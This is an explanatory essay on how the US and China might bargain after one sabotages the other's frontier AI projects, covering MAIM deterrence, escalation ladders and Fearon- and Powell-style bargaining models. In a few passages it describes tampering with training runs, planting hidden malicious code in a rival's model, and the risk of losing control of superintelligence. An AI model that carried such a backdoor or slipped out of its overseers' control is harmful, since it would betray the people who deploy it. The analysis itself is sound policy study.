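# Crisis bargaining between great powers over AI sabotage and cyber disruption

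## What AI sabotage is and why one great power might attempt it

AI sabotage is deliberate harm by a state to a rival's AI models, training runs, data centres, chips, power supply or staff. The attacker is called the saboteur, and its target the sabotaged state. An attack would probably lead to crisis bargaining, in which each side uses threats, limited force and offers to get its way while both want to avoid war. The subject is still mostly theoretical. In *Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage, David Abecassis asked why no state had yet been seen going beyond export controls to stop a rival's AI progress, but he left the question open.

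Suppose that a leading American laboratory is four months into training its largest model when its engineers discover that somebody has tampered with the run. The corruption predates most of the saved copies, so the company has lost months of work, and nobody can be certain that its older models are clean. American intelligence agencies suspect a Chinese service with moderate confidence, but they cannot publish the evidence without revealing how they got it. The president's advisers offer three options. The country can absorb the damage and start again with better security, retaliate against Chinese AI projects or other targets, or open talks with Beijing, perhaps about the pace of AI development, which may be what the saboteur wanted. The same scenario could occur in reverse, with a laboratory in Hangzhou sabotaged, the Americans under suspicion, and the Chinese leadership facing the same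 three options.

Accepting the loss means not retaliating in any way that risks a wider conflict. A state that does so can continue its AI plans unchanged or slow them down.

### What a rival could damage

A frontier AI project, which trains the most advanced models anybody can build, needs hardware, electricity, files and people. The hardware is the most conspicuous part. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, put the requirement at many thousands of advanced chips, which companies house in very large data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, observe that the hardware costs billions of dollars and that the data centres give off too much heat for a state to move them easily underground, out of reach of conventional weapons. They also consider the supply chains for the best chips so fragile that a powerful state could block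 them for months or years. Damage to a supply chain reduces the computing power a country can add later, while damage to a data centre removes computing power it already has. Every data centre also needs a grid connection and fibre-optic cables, without which its chips sit idle.

A model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the files has the model. Copying leaves the owner's model intact, so it is espionage rather than sabotage, but it also narrows the gap between the two countries, which is one aim of sabotage.

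Tampering with a training run is harder to assess. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely as they train it, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the end and could go back to the last good copy. On that view, the sabotaged state loses some weeks or months but little else. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney points to a worse possibility: a rival might plant hidden malicious code in the model, or simply claim to have done so. A government that could not rule this out would hesitate to use the model for military planning or anything else that mattered, and going back to a saved copy would not restore its confidence. Making the claim would take little effort, but the saboteur would be confessing to an attack.

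Sabotage could also target staff, and Delaney includes the assassination of leading researchers among the things a desperate rival might do. A company can restore files and rebuild a data centre, but it cannot bring back researchers who have been killed. A government might write off a ruined training run as a commercial misfortune, but it would find it much harder to dismiss killings that way.

Analysts disagree about how long rivals will be able to carry out such sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect that developers could spread training over many sites, move to other facilities after an attack or build hardened data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defences take time and effort, which a laboratory in a race can hardly spare. Barnett and Scher say sabotage requires security at the main projects to be good enough to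 keep out criminals and terrorists, but poor enough that a rival state can both watch the work and interfere with it.

### The ladder of attacks

Most of the debate goes back to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran the data company Scale AI. They arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. Escalation means that a conflict becomes more intense (vertical escalation) or spreads to other places or issues (horizontal escalation). The ladder starts with covert sabotage, followed by overt cyberattacks, kinetic (physical) attacks, and finally broader hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI.

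Delaney's ladder has more steps and stays closer to AI for most of its length. For simplicity he casts China as the attacker. In ascending order of severity he lists:

1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. physical sabotage of data centres for which no state admits responsibility;
3. frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. strikes with conventional missiles on data centres and the power grid;
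5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics of every kind across much of the continental United States.

He expects the attacks to become much less likely further down this list. Only cyberattacks are already a normal part of relations between states. He thinks an electromagnetic pulse is the only attack that could set American AI back by years almost regardless of how well the country had defended its data centres, and it is also the hardest to tell apart from the start of a nuclear war.

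In his reading of the proposal, Abecassis gives two reasons for an attacker to escalate step by step instead of starting with the attack most likely to work. Gradual escalation lets the other side back down before much harm has happened, and the attacker has to try milder attacks because it does not know in advance whether they will be enough. Delaney adds that the victim learns something from each step about what the attacker will not tolerate.

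The steps are not evenly spaced, however. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical strikes as a last resort, so, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Chinese long-range missiles add to the danger because, on Delaney's reading of the evidence, Beijing seemingly cannot launch them in a way that would let Washington know the warheads were conventional. A saboteur whose cyber operations fail may therefore find that most of its remaining options look to the other side like the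 start of a nuclear war. This makes the lowest steps by far the most likely place for a crisis to begin, and it means that a government cannot be much reassured by having many steps left.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and because every major power would face the same threat, none would make such a bid.

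The reasoning starts from superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Delaney uses a narrower and perhaps more useful definition, a system that exceeds human abilities in every domain that matters strategically. The danger to other states comes from one country reaching superintelligence well before the others. If two countries reached it a week apart, the balance between them might hardly change. Hendrycks and Khoja describe how a large gap could open through an "intelligence recursion", fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. A country that started one with a lead of a few months might finish it with an enormous lead, because each generation of systems would speed up work on the next.

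A lead of that size could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no rival could stop it from getting its way. Wildeford and Delaney write that even a nuclear-armed adversary could no longer put up significant resistance. Hendrycks and Khoja imagine the leader developing new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, including missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. A rival would expect to be at the leading state's mercy if that state kept control of its superintelligence, and to be threatened by the system itself, along with everyone else, if it lost control. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, since nothing could hold the leader to them afterwards.

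According to this argument, the rival has a strong reason to interfere, and it has the means because AI projects are so exposed. It will therefore act before the project succeeds. The leading state can foresee this, so it has good reason not to race for dominance, and AI development slows on both sides. Delaney breaks the argument into three premises (that China expects disempowerment, that it will attack, and that Washington will back down) and is not sure of any of them.

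MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. The forecast is that states will threaten AI projects in this way whether or not anybody adopts a doctrine about it. The recommendation is that governments should make the practice more orderly, with clearer limits and some inspection. One can reject the recommendation and still take the forecast seriously. The invented crisis above depends on only part of the forecast, because if MAIM had worked as described, the laboratory would have held back, or its government would have held it back, before anyone touched the training run. Actual sabotage means that the threat failed to deter, or that the saboteur never made it clearly enough to be understood.

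By this logic, any great power could be the saboteur or the target. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the TIME article that introduced the paper to a wider public, supposes that China has taken the lead over American laboratories and asks how the United States might reasonably respond. Delaney thinks that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because China can hope to compete in AI and Russia cannot. Likewise, between the United States and China, whichever is behind has less need of sabotage if it believes it can catch up, either through its own work or by stealing model weights.

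In this account, the motive for sabotage depends largely on what a state believes about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong, and they are open to challenge. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one country absolute superiority. He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound disadvantage and regard the competition as gradual, with wide application mattering as much as having the best model. If he is right, the motive for the higher steps of the ladder is weak at present. But he grants that perceptions matter at least as much as facts, and that leaders who came to expect a sudden and total shift might act on that expectation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise traces the race itself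 to the expectation that the first state to build human-level AI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

A state might also interfere with a rival's project for smaller reasons that do not depend on a belief in superintelligence. It might want a few months to catch up, or to show that it can reach the other side's laboratories. Such motives would justify a cyberattack much more readily than a missile strike.

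### A threat to strike first

The name deliberately echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being hit. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a similar dynamic, in which no power attempts a strategic monopoly because the attempt would bring a crippling response. In both cases, each side leaves the other alone because neither can protect what it values most.

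Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, and the threat works as long as the weapons that would deliver it can survive. Under MAIM, a state strikes a rival that has attacked nobody, because of what the rival has built. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that MAD rests on retaliation and MAIM on preemption, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "preventive" sabotage, which is more exact. A preventive attack is made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later, while strategists usually keep "preemptive" for a strike against an enemy who is about to attack. Mazarr goes further and says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

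Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and that they find missing or doubtful in the AI case. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, it is visible in time to respond, and the attacker is known. The victim's means of retaliation would very probably survive, and the retaliation would very probably succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all of this about each other. AI progress, by contrast, is continuous and partly hidden, and an attack on it may be anonymous and may fail.

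Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such comparisons judge MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. A state would disrupt a project because it saw an imminent threat, and for that it needs neither a surviving arsenal nor a known culprit. This seems a fair defence of the saboteur's reasoning, but it leaves out how the sabotaged state might respond. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation might itself deter an attack on AI projects, and that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review kept open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The parallel with Iran is weakest here, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. A state considering sabotage would therefore still have to take retaliation into account.

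Deterrence means making a threat to prevent an action. Compellence means threatening or hurting a rival to make it stop or undo something it is already doing. MAIM is deterrence as long as no one has begun the forbidden project. But frontier AI development is already under way in both countries, so a state that corrupts a training run to slow its rival is engaged in compellence. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because the target has to change course publicly, whereas a state that has held back can say it never meant to act.

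Abecassis also distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits of success. Sabotage of an AI project looks like denial. He argues, however, that it would probably only delay the project, and that a state would accept a delay if it believed that world dominance, or its own survival, depended on finishing. To deter more strongly, the threat would have to extend to other targets, which would make it punishment and greatly increase the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja do not accept that delay is worthless. They say that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by doing so. Both points can be true, which suggests that a single act of sabotage is unlikely to be decisive.

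### How far AI research has been automated

Governments have more reason to worry about an intelligence recursion now that AI systems contribute a good deal to AI research. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). That is the company's own figure. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside check after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised a further conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most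 important contributions to training new models on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

By Hendrycks and Khoja's definition, this is AI-assisted research and no recursion has begun. A rival's defence ministry would still have grounds for concern, since the trend is towards the activity they say warrants disruption. It would also have trouble judging how close the danger was. McCandlish himself said that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted much of the METR report for fear of showing others how to go faster. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A foreign intelligence service would have less information than METR had, and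 a frightened government with poor information could well attack too early.

If it does, the other side must decide how to respond. When would a great power accept the loss? How would its leaders weigh the harm from escalation against the harm from falling behind? And what changes if the two powers are already in another dispute, especially over Taiwan?

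## How a state weighs accepting the loss against retaliating

If retaliation for a ruined training run led to war, both sides would probably wish they had settled, even the winner, who could have had the same terms without the casualties. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, says the central puzzle about war is why governments sometimes fight when they know beforehand that fighting harms both sides. He explains it with a small bargaining model, which is a good place to start because it separates the settlements both sides could accept from the reasons they might fail to reach one.

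### What both sides would prefer to war

Suppose the two states disagree over how freely the sabotaged state may continue its AI programme. A line from 0 to 1 represents the possible settlements. At 1, the programme continues without limits and the saboteur leaves it alone. At 0, the sabotaged state gives up frontier development. Points in between might represent a slower pace or some inspection. If the states go to war, the winner imposes its preferred outcome. The sabotaged state wins with probability p, and fighting causes losses of a for the sabotaged state and b for the saboteur.

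War is then worth p − a to the sabotaged state and 1 − p − b to the saboteur. A settlement that gives the sabotaged state x leaves the saboteur with 1 − x. The sabotaged state prefers this to war if x is above p − a, and the saboteur prefers it if x is below p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − a and p + b to fighting. This bargaining range always exists in the model because both sides always lose something by fighting.

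With p = 0.6, a = 0.1 and b = 0.15, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. The sabotaged state would rather fight than accept 0.45, and the saboteur would rather fight than allow 0.8, but at 0.6 neither would gain from war. The width of the range is a + b, or 0.25 in this case, and doesn't depend on p. Greater strength therefore lets a state hold out for a better settlement but doesn't by itself give it a reason to fight.

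Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of what is in dispute, so the costs of the same war are small to a government that expects AI to settle who dominates the world and large to one that sees a commercial dispute. If both governments came to believe that AI would decide everything, a might fall to 0.02 and b to 0.03, and the range would narrow to between 0.58 and 0.63. It would still exist, but negotiators could easily miss it. Nuclear weapons widen the range. A nuclear war might cost each side more than the whole dispute was worth, so that a and b both exceeded 1. Each side would then rather concede everything in dispute than fight, and the model could not predict where they would settle.

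### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. One side may have private information that it has reason to hide or distort, or there may be commitment problems. He considers a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, weaker.

One of Fearon's examples of private information closely resembles sabotage: one state changes the situation on its own, and the other must then acquiesce or go to war. A saboteur that knew exactly how much damage its rival would tolerate would do that much and stop, and there would be no war. In the example above, it would push the sabotaged state down to 0.5. But the saboteur does not know how its rival weighs the costs of fighting. Taking more increases its gain if the rival acquiesces, but also makes the rival more likely to fight. Fearon proves that under broad conditions the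 best choice for a state in this position carries some chance of war, so an attack that starts a war was not necessarily a mistake.

The saboteur could ask what its rival would fight over, but the rival would have good reason to exaggerate. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Russia would have given the same warning whether or not it meant to fight, and the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

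States also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about its own reformed army, but Russia would not have believed Japan if it had simply said so, and Japan would have lost its advantage by publishing its war plans. A saboteur with additional malicious code hidden in its rival's data centres would have the same difficulty, because it could prove the code was there only by showing the rival where to look.

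Mutual optimism of this kind can eliminate the bargaining range. In the numerical example, the sabotaged state thinks the saboteur has a 0.4 chance of winning. If the saboteur puts its own chance at 0.5, it will demand more and the range will shrink to between 0.5 and 0.65. If it puts its chance above 0.65, no range remains. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that AI makes such disagreements more likely. AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, assessments of what they can do are imprecise, and a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it.

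By Fearon's strict standard, only the secret cyberattack counts as private information. Two military staffs can draw different conclusions from the same test results because they handle a hard problem differently, even when neither is hiding anything from the other. Exchanging information would do little to resolve that disagreement, so the difficulty with AI may be worse than the one Fearon describes.

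A commitment problem arises when one side will later be strong enough to break a settlement and cannot bind itself to keep it, which is an obvious worry while AI is improving quickly. Indivisible stakes are ones the two sides cannot share. Fearon doubts that many disputes involve them, because states can usually add payments, bring in other issues or take turns. He mentions Mafia families who shared out construction contracts by lottery. Superintelligence looks indivisible because only one country can be first to build it. Governments could not easily hold a lottery for it, but they could bargain over the pace of development or the amount of computing power each side used.

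*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds the costs of peace to the usual causes of war. Guarding every laboratory and power line for years might cost a government so much that a short conflict seemed cheaper. This seems a weak motive for nuclear war, but it could well matter when a state is choosing between enduring constant sabotage and hitting back hard once.

### How much risk is worth running

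Retaliating does not amount to choosing war. It means accepting some chance of war, and leaders have to judge how large a chance is worth accepting. Let standing firm successfully be worth w, conceding c, and war −W. Conceding here means accepting the loss and leaving the saboteur unpunished. If standing firm carries a risk r of war, it is worth (1 − r)w − rW on average, which is better than conceding as long as

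r < (w − c)/(w + W).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest probability of war at which the state still prefers to stand firm. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) derives the same formula for nuclear crises, writing the payoff from conceding as a loss, and calls the result a state's resolve.

If w = 10 and W = 190, the denominator is 200. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

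| How leaders see conceding | Value of conceding (c) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| A few lost weeks | 9 | 0.5% |
| A few lost months | 6 | 2% |
| Loss of everything they hoped to gain | 0 | 5% |
| Expected subjugation | −50 | 30% |

The attack and the possible war might be identical in all four cases, which differ only in what leaders expect to happen after they concede. Yet a government in the last row would accept fifteen times the risk that a government in the second row would. Doubling the cost of war to 380 makes less difference, lowering the limit from 2 to about 1 per cent in the second row and from 30 to about 15 per cent in the last.

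The possibility of subjugation can affect the decision even when leaders think it unlikely. Suppose they think conceding will probably cost them a few months (worth 6) but might lead to subjugation (worth −50). If they give subjugation a 10 per cent chance, the value of conceding falls to 0.4 and the critical risk rises from 2 to 4.8 per cent. If they give it a 25 per cent chance, the critical risk rises to 9 per cent. An adviser who persuades the cabinet that the chance of subjugation is one in four therefore more than quadruples the risk of war it should be willing to run, without any new evidence about the attack.

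The same beliefs about AI also raise the saboteur's critical risk. A state that attacked because it feared subjugation would be reluctant to stop, and if its victim sees the attack as the start of its own subjugation, both states will be prepared to run large risks.

In *Accommodation*, Moritz Graefrath (2026) makes a general case for conceding more often. He argues that a great power should consider conceding when the issue is vital to the rival but of limited importance to itself, and when the rival's aims are probably limited. A confrontation under those conditions is damaging, and it is also likely to fail because the rival will doubt that a state with so little at stake would fight. The opposing view, known as the "lessons of Munich", is that a concession only encourages an aggressor to demand more. Graefrath replies that few states have had ambitions like Hitler's, and that conquered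 territory rarely makes further conquest easier.

The reply works less well for AI. Nationalism and knowledge-based economies have reduced the returns to conquest, as Graefrath says, but an early lead in AI research might help a country extend that lead. Where it does, one concession could lead to worse ones. His reasoning holds where progress is gradual and the sabotaged state can make up a lost month, which gives it good reason to concede.

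### Threats that leave something to chance

Nobody would believe a president who threatened to start a nuclear war over a sabotaged training run, because if each side can destroy the other, carrying out the threat would be suicidal. Nuclear powers still put pressure on each other in crises by taking steps that make an accidental or unintended war more likely, as Schelling (1980) explained in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A state might put forces on alert, send ships into disputed waters or attack systems whose failure could alarm the other side. Each step endangers both states, so the rival has to decide whether the dispute is worth another increase in the risk.

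Powell compares this kind of brinkmanship to an auction in which the states bid with risk. The state willing to bid more prevails, but both bear the level of risk reached when the loser drops out. If both know from the start who will bid higher, the weaker bidder stays out, because it would run a risk and lose anyway. Crises therefore arise only when it is unclear which state is more resolute. By Powell's reasoning, the hope in *Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM can prevent escalation depends on its being fairly clear which state is more resolute. It is hard to see how that could be clear when governments disagree about how much AI matters.

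States generally run much less risk than their critical risk, which is the risk they would accept if doing so were sure to make them prevail. In one of Powell's numerical examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. In a real crisis, holding on a little longer only makes the rival somewhat more likely to give up, while the danger keeps growing. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, an earlier paper by Powell, questioned the common assumption that the more resolute state always wins. The more resolute state can lose if it overestimates its rival's resolve and drops out early.

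Leaders can engage in brinkmanship without being reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg on the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when senior American officials believed that war could come without anyone deciding to start it. They accepted some of that risk to limit Soviet options, and they preferred pressing on to backing down, though they disliked both.

This reasoning, however, assumes that both sides think a nuclear war is worse than giving in. If leaders came to regard subjugation as no better than war, so that c fell to −190 in the example, the critical risk would rise to 100 per cent, and they could credibly threaten a deliberate war. This is why talk of AI as a matter of national survival is dangerous, particularly if people in government mean it literally.

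### Making resolve believable

Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, and have also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds, so a rival has to allow for both. Fearon's model shows why a plain statement is not enough. If tough words always led to a smaller attack, every state would use them, and they would carry no information. A credible signal has to impose a burden that a less determined state would not want to bear.

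*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of cost. A leader can sink costs by spending up front, for example on mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by creating audience costs, the political damage they would suffer at home for making a threat and failing to carry it out. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to Schelling's work in the 1950s, when the United States needed to convince others that it would go to war to defend interests all over the world.

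Audience costs raise a state's critical risk by making it worse to concede. Suppose the president names the saboteur on television and promises a response. Backing down would then be humiliating, so the value of conceding might fall from 6 to 2, which would double the critical risk from 2 to 4 per cent. This makes the threat more credible, which is useful if the saboteur gives way. But if the saboteur has also made promises to its own public, both leaders will find it harder to stop. Fearon warns that costly signals can increase the risk of war. A leader who thinks the loss is bearable therefore has good reason to say little in public until the cabinet has decided.

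A rival may learn more from quiet diplomacy than Fearon's simple model allows. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) analyses crises over two issues at once and finds that statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker can change a rival's beliefs dramatically. The United States and China always have several disputes under way, so a private message about which one matters most might be worth sending. The paper also finds that war can become more likely when the state receiving a threat becomes less likely to fight, so a reputation for giving way may not prevent war.

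Officials would probably be most persuaded to retaliate by the argument from reputation, which holds that if the country does nothing, the saboteur will strike again. *Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager 2026) describes a similar problem in American policy in Asia, where repeated hints that commitments are negotiable invite China to probe for the point at which the United States hesitates. Fearon notes that a state can build a reputation if it expects to face sufficiently similar situations again. Sabotage of AI projects fits that condition well, since the same two governments would face each other over later training runs. There is less reason to conclude that a state that absorbs a cyberattack would also abandon an ally. Better security would help whether or not the state retaliates, and a failed attempt would also teach the saboteur that further sabotage is less likely to work.

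### Retaliation in kind

The sabotaged state could also damage one of the saboteur's AI projects to about the same extent and stop there. Powell mentions a similar, older idea in nuclear strategy, limited attacks on things the enemy values, which received much less attention than brinkmanship. A threat to retaliate in kind is easier to believe than a threat of war because carrying it out is not suicidal. Retaliation also restores some of the state's lost position, since a rival whose own project is set back three months has gained less from its attack.

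Mild retaliation would probably achieve less than forcing the saboteur to back down completely. If it is worth 8, where full success is worth 10 and accepting the loss 6, the critical risk is 2/198, or about 1 per cent. The risk from a covert operation against a training run might well fall below that limit, but the risk from a missile strike on a data centre would almost certainly exceed it. So a government that thinks the loss bearable may still have reason to retaliate, if it uses only the mildest methods.

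A state can retaliate against its rival's AI projects only if it can get into them. Otherwise, it may only be able to retaliate outside AI, where it is much harder to agree on what counts as equal damage.

A state weighing retaliation also has to consider when the exchange would end. The saboteur may regard the response as a fresh attack, or may think it did more harm than the original sabotage. If every exchange carries a 1 per cent risk of war, ten exchanges carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* says that Schelling advised a senior Pentagon official on Vietnam, and presumes that his theory of coercive bargaining shaped the official's hopes for Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that began in 1965. Schelling later denied any direct influence on policy. The bombing lasted more than three years, and North Vietnam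 kept fighting.

The length of a conflict matters in itself. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war between nuclear powers in which an accidental nuclear exchange is possible at any moment. Evenly matched sides fight for longer, so they face that danger for longer. If the nuclear hazard in his equations is set at a tenth of the parameter that governs how fast the war ends by conventional means, an even fight ends in a nuclear exchange about 2.4 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.9 per cent when one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

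Schram concludes that nuclear risk can make states act more aggressively because they want to finish the conflict quickly. He cites the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and India's conduct in Kashmir in 2019. His model covers conventional war and would need some adjustment for sabotage, but it suggests that a government that expected retaliation in kind to lead to a long series of small exchanges might prefer to strike one heavy blow or do nothing. Schram also finds that nuclear risk can weaken a defender's will to escalate, so it could push the sabotaged state toward either harsher retaliation or restraint.

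### Whether leaders reason like this

Schelling partly accepts the objection that leaders do not work out probabilities before they act. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had calculated the odds first. People expect a country to defend its homeland, even hopelessly, and its enemies know it. The response to an attack on a privately owned data centre on home soil is less certain. Some leaders would treat it as an attack on the nation, and others as an expensive crime. That first reaction may determine how they value conceding before anyone has estimated the risk of war.

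Fearon deliberately leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others bear the harm. Both kinds exist, so his model cannot predict what a particular government will do, but it can still be used to identify what would push a government toward accepting the loss or retaliating. For example, even a president who has never heard of critical risk will probably take more chances if advisers say that conceding would end the country's independence.

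Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, challenges the model more directly. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, usually what they had before, and they often gamble to avoid a certain loss even though they would refuse a similar gamble for a gain. Fearon assumes that leaders are neutral towards risk or dislike it, and names Hitler as a possible exception. Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, notes that formal bargaining models rest on expected utility and routinely treat attitudes to risk as fixed personal traits. If prospect theory is right, those attitudes depend on the situation, and a state that has just lost months of work will be more inclined to gamble.

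Measured from the state's position before the attack, full success is worth 0 because it restores what the state had, accepting the loss is worth −4, and war is worth −200. Under ordinary expected utility, the critical risk is still 2 per cent. In prospect theory, each further unit of loss hurts a little less than the one before. With a standard exponent of 0.88, war feels about 31 times as bad as the lost months, rather than 50 times, and the critical risk rises to about 3.2 per cent.

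But under prospect theory, people also give small probabilities too much weight. A leader who treats a 2 per cent chance of war as 6 per cent will be more cautious than the formula implies, which could cancel or outweigh the extra appetite for risk. The theory therefore best supports a prediction of more risk-taking when conceding looks disastrous and the chance of war is no longer small. It also gives a government that wants to accept the loss a reason to wait, because people may get used to a setback and stop comparing everything with their position before it.

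The objection that nobody can know the numbers is harder to answer. The probability of an accidental nuclear war and the chance that a rival with better AI would use it to dominate everyone else are both guesses. The formula can still show how confident leaders would have to be that conceding would lead to subjugation before retaliation made sense. If retaliation carries a 5 per cent risk of war, then with the figures used above it is worthwhile only if the value of conceding is below 0, which requires at least an 11 per cent chance of subjugation. At a 1 per cent risk of war, retaliation is worthwhile even with no chance of subjugation, and at 20 per cent the required chance rises to about 64 per cent.

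No intelligence agency could measure the chance of subjugation to within a few percentage points, but a cabinet can still ask whether it thinks the chance is closer to one in ten or two in three. It should also ask who supplied the estimate, because laboratories and armed services both stand to gain from a high one. When the answers are very uncertain, another advantage of accepting the loss is that the state can still retaliate in six months if the saboteur turns out to want more, as long as it has not fallen too far behind by then.

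## Why a shifting balance of AI power can block a settlement

A government that accepts the loss from sabotage can retaliate later only if it is still strong enough. If the balance of power is about to shift against it, it may lose most of its ability to bargain by waiting. The saboteur's assurances won't help much, because it can break them once it is ahead. This is the commitment problem, and it can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other.

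Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that commitment problems explain wars that uncertainty cannot. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have made a settlement easier. Instead, after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain grew more confident that it faced an enemy it was unwilling to satisfy, and within months the two countries were at war.

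### A promise the stronger side would not keep

Suppose one state expects to lose ground (the declining state) and its rival expects to gain it (the rising state). They are disputing something worth 1 today and F in the future. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. The declining state would win with probability p today but only with probability q later, and war costs it k either time.

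Fighting today is worth p(1 + F) − k. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it today is everything now in dispute, which is worth 1. Later, the rising state need offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is qF − k, or nothing if that is negative. The declining state therefore attacks when

p(1 + F) − k > 1 + max(0, qF − k).

Let F = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. At k = 0.5, war today is worth 5 and waiting is worth 1.5, so the state attacks. At k = 20, war today is worth −14.5 and waiting is worth 1, so it waits. War and waiting are worth the same at k = 4.5.

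Even at k = 0.5, both sides would gain from a deal. If war also costs the rising state 0.5, each can expect 5 of the total 11 from fighting, so an even split would leave both better off. Even if the declining state got everything today, it would need at least 4 of the 10 future units to match what it expects from war. But by then the rising state could expect 8.5 from a war, so it would leave its rival at most 1.5. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to fighting, but both know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

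Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, what the rising state can secure by force grows from 5 to 8.5, a shift of 3.5, while the surplus is only 1. If each side lost more than 1.75 by fighting, the surplus would exceed 3.5, and the rising state could make a large enough promise and keep it. If each side's loss is between 1.75 and 4.5, peace depends on whether the declining state expects generosity later or the hardest possible bargain.

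Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on its speed as well as its size. Powell also analyses a dispute that lasts for many periods, in which war destroys a share d of whatever the states are fighting over. If they care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall in one period by an amount Δ such that Δ(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the value, the fall has to be more than 25 percentage points. A sudden fall of 40 points would therefore lead to war, but four falls of 10 points would not, because the two sides could adjust their settlement after each one. If war would destroy half the value or more, no shift is large enough to make the declining state attack. The same loss of position is therefore far less likely to lead to war between nuclear powers than between states that can fight without destroying much.

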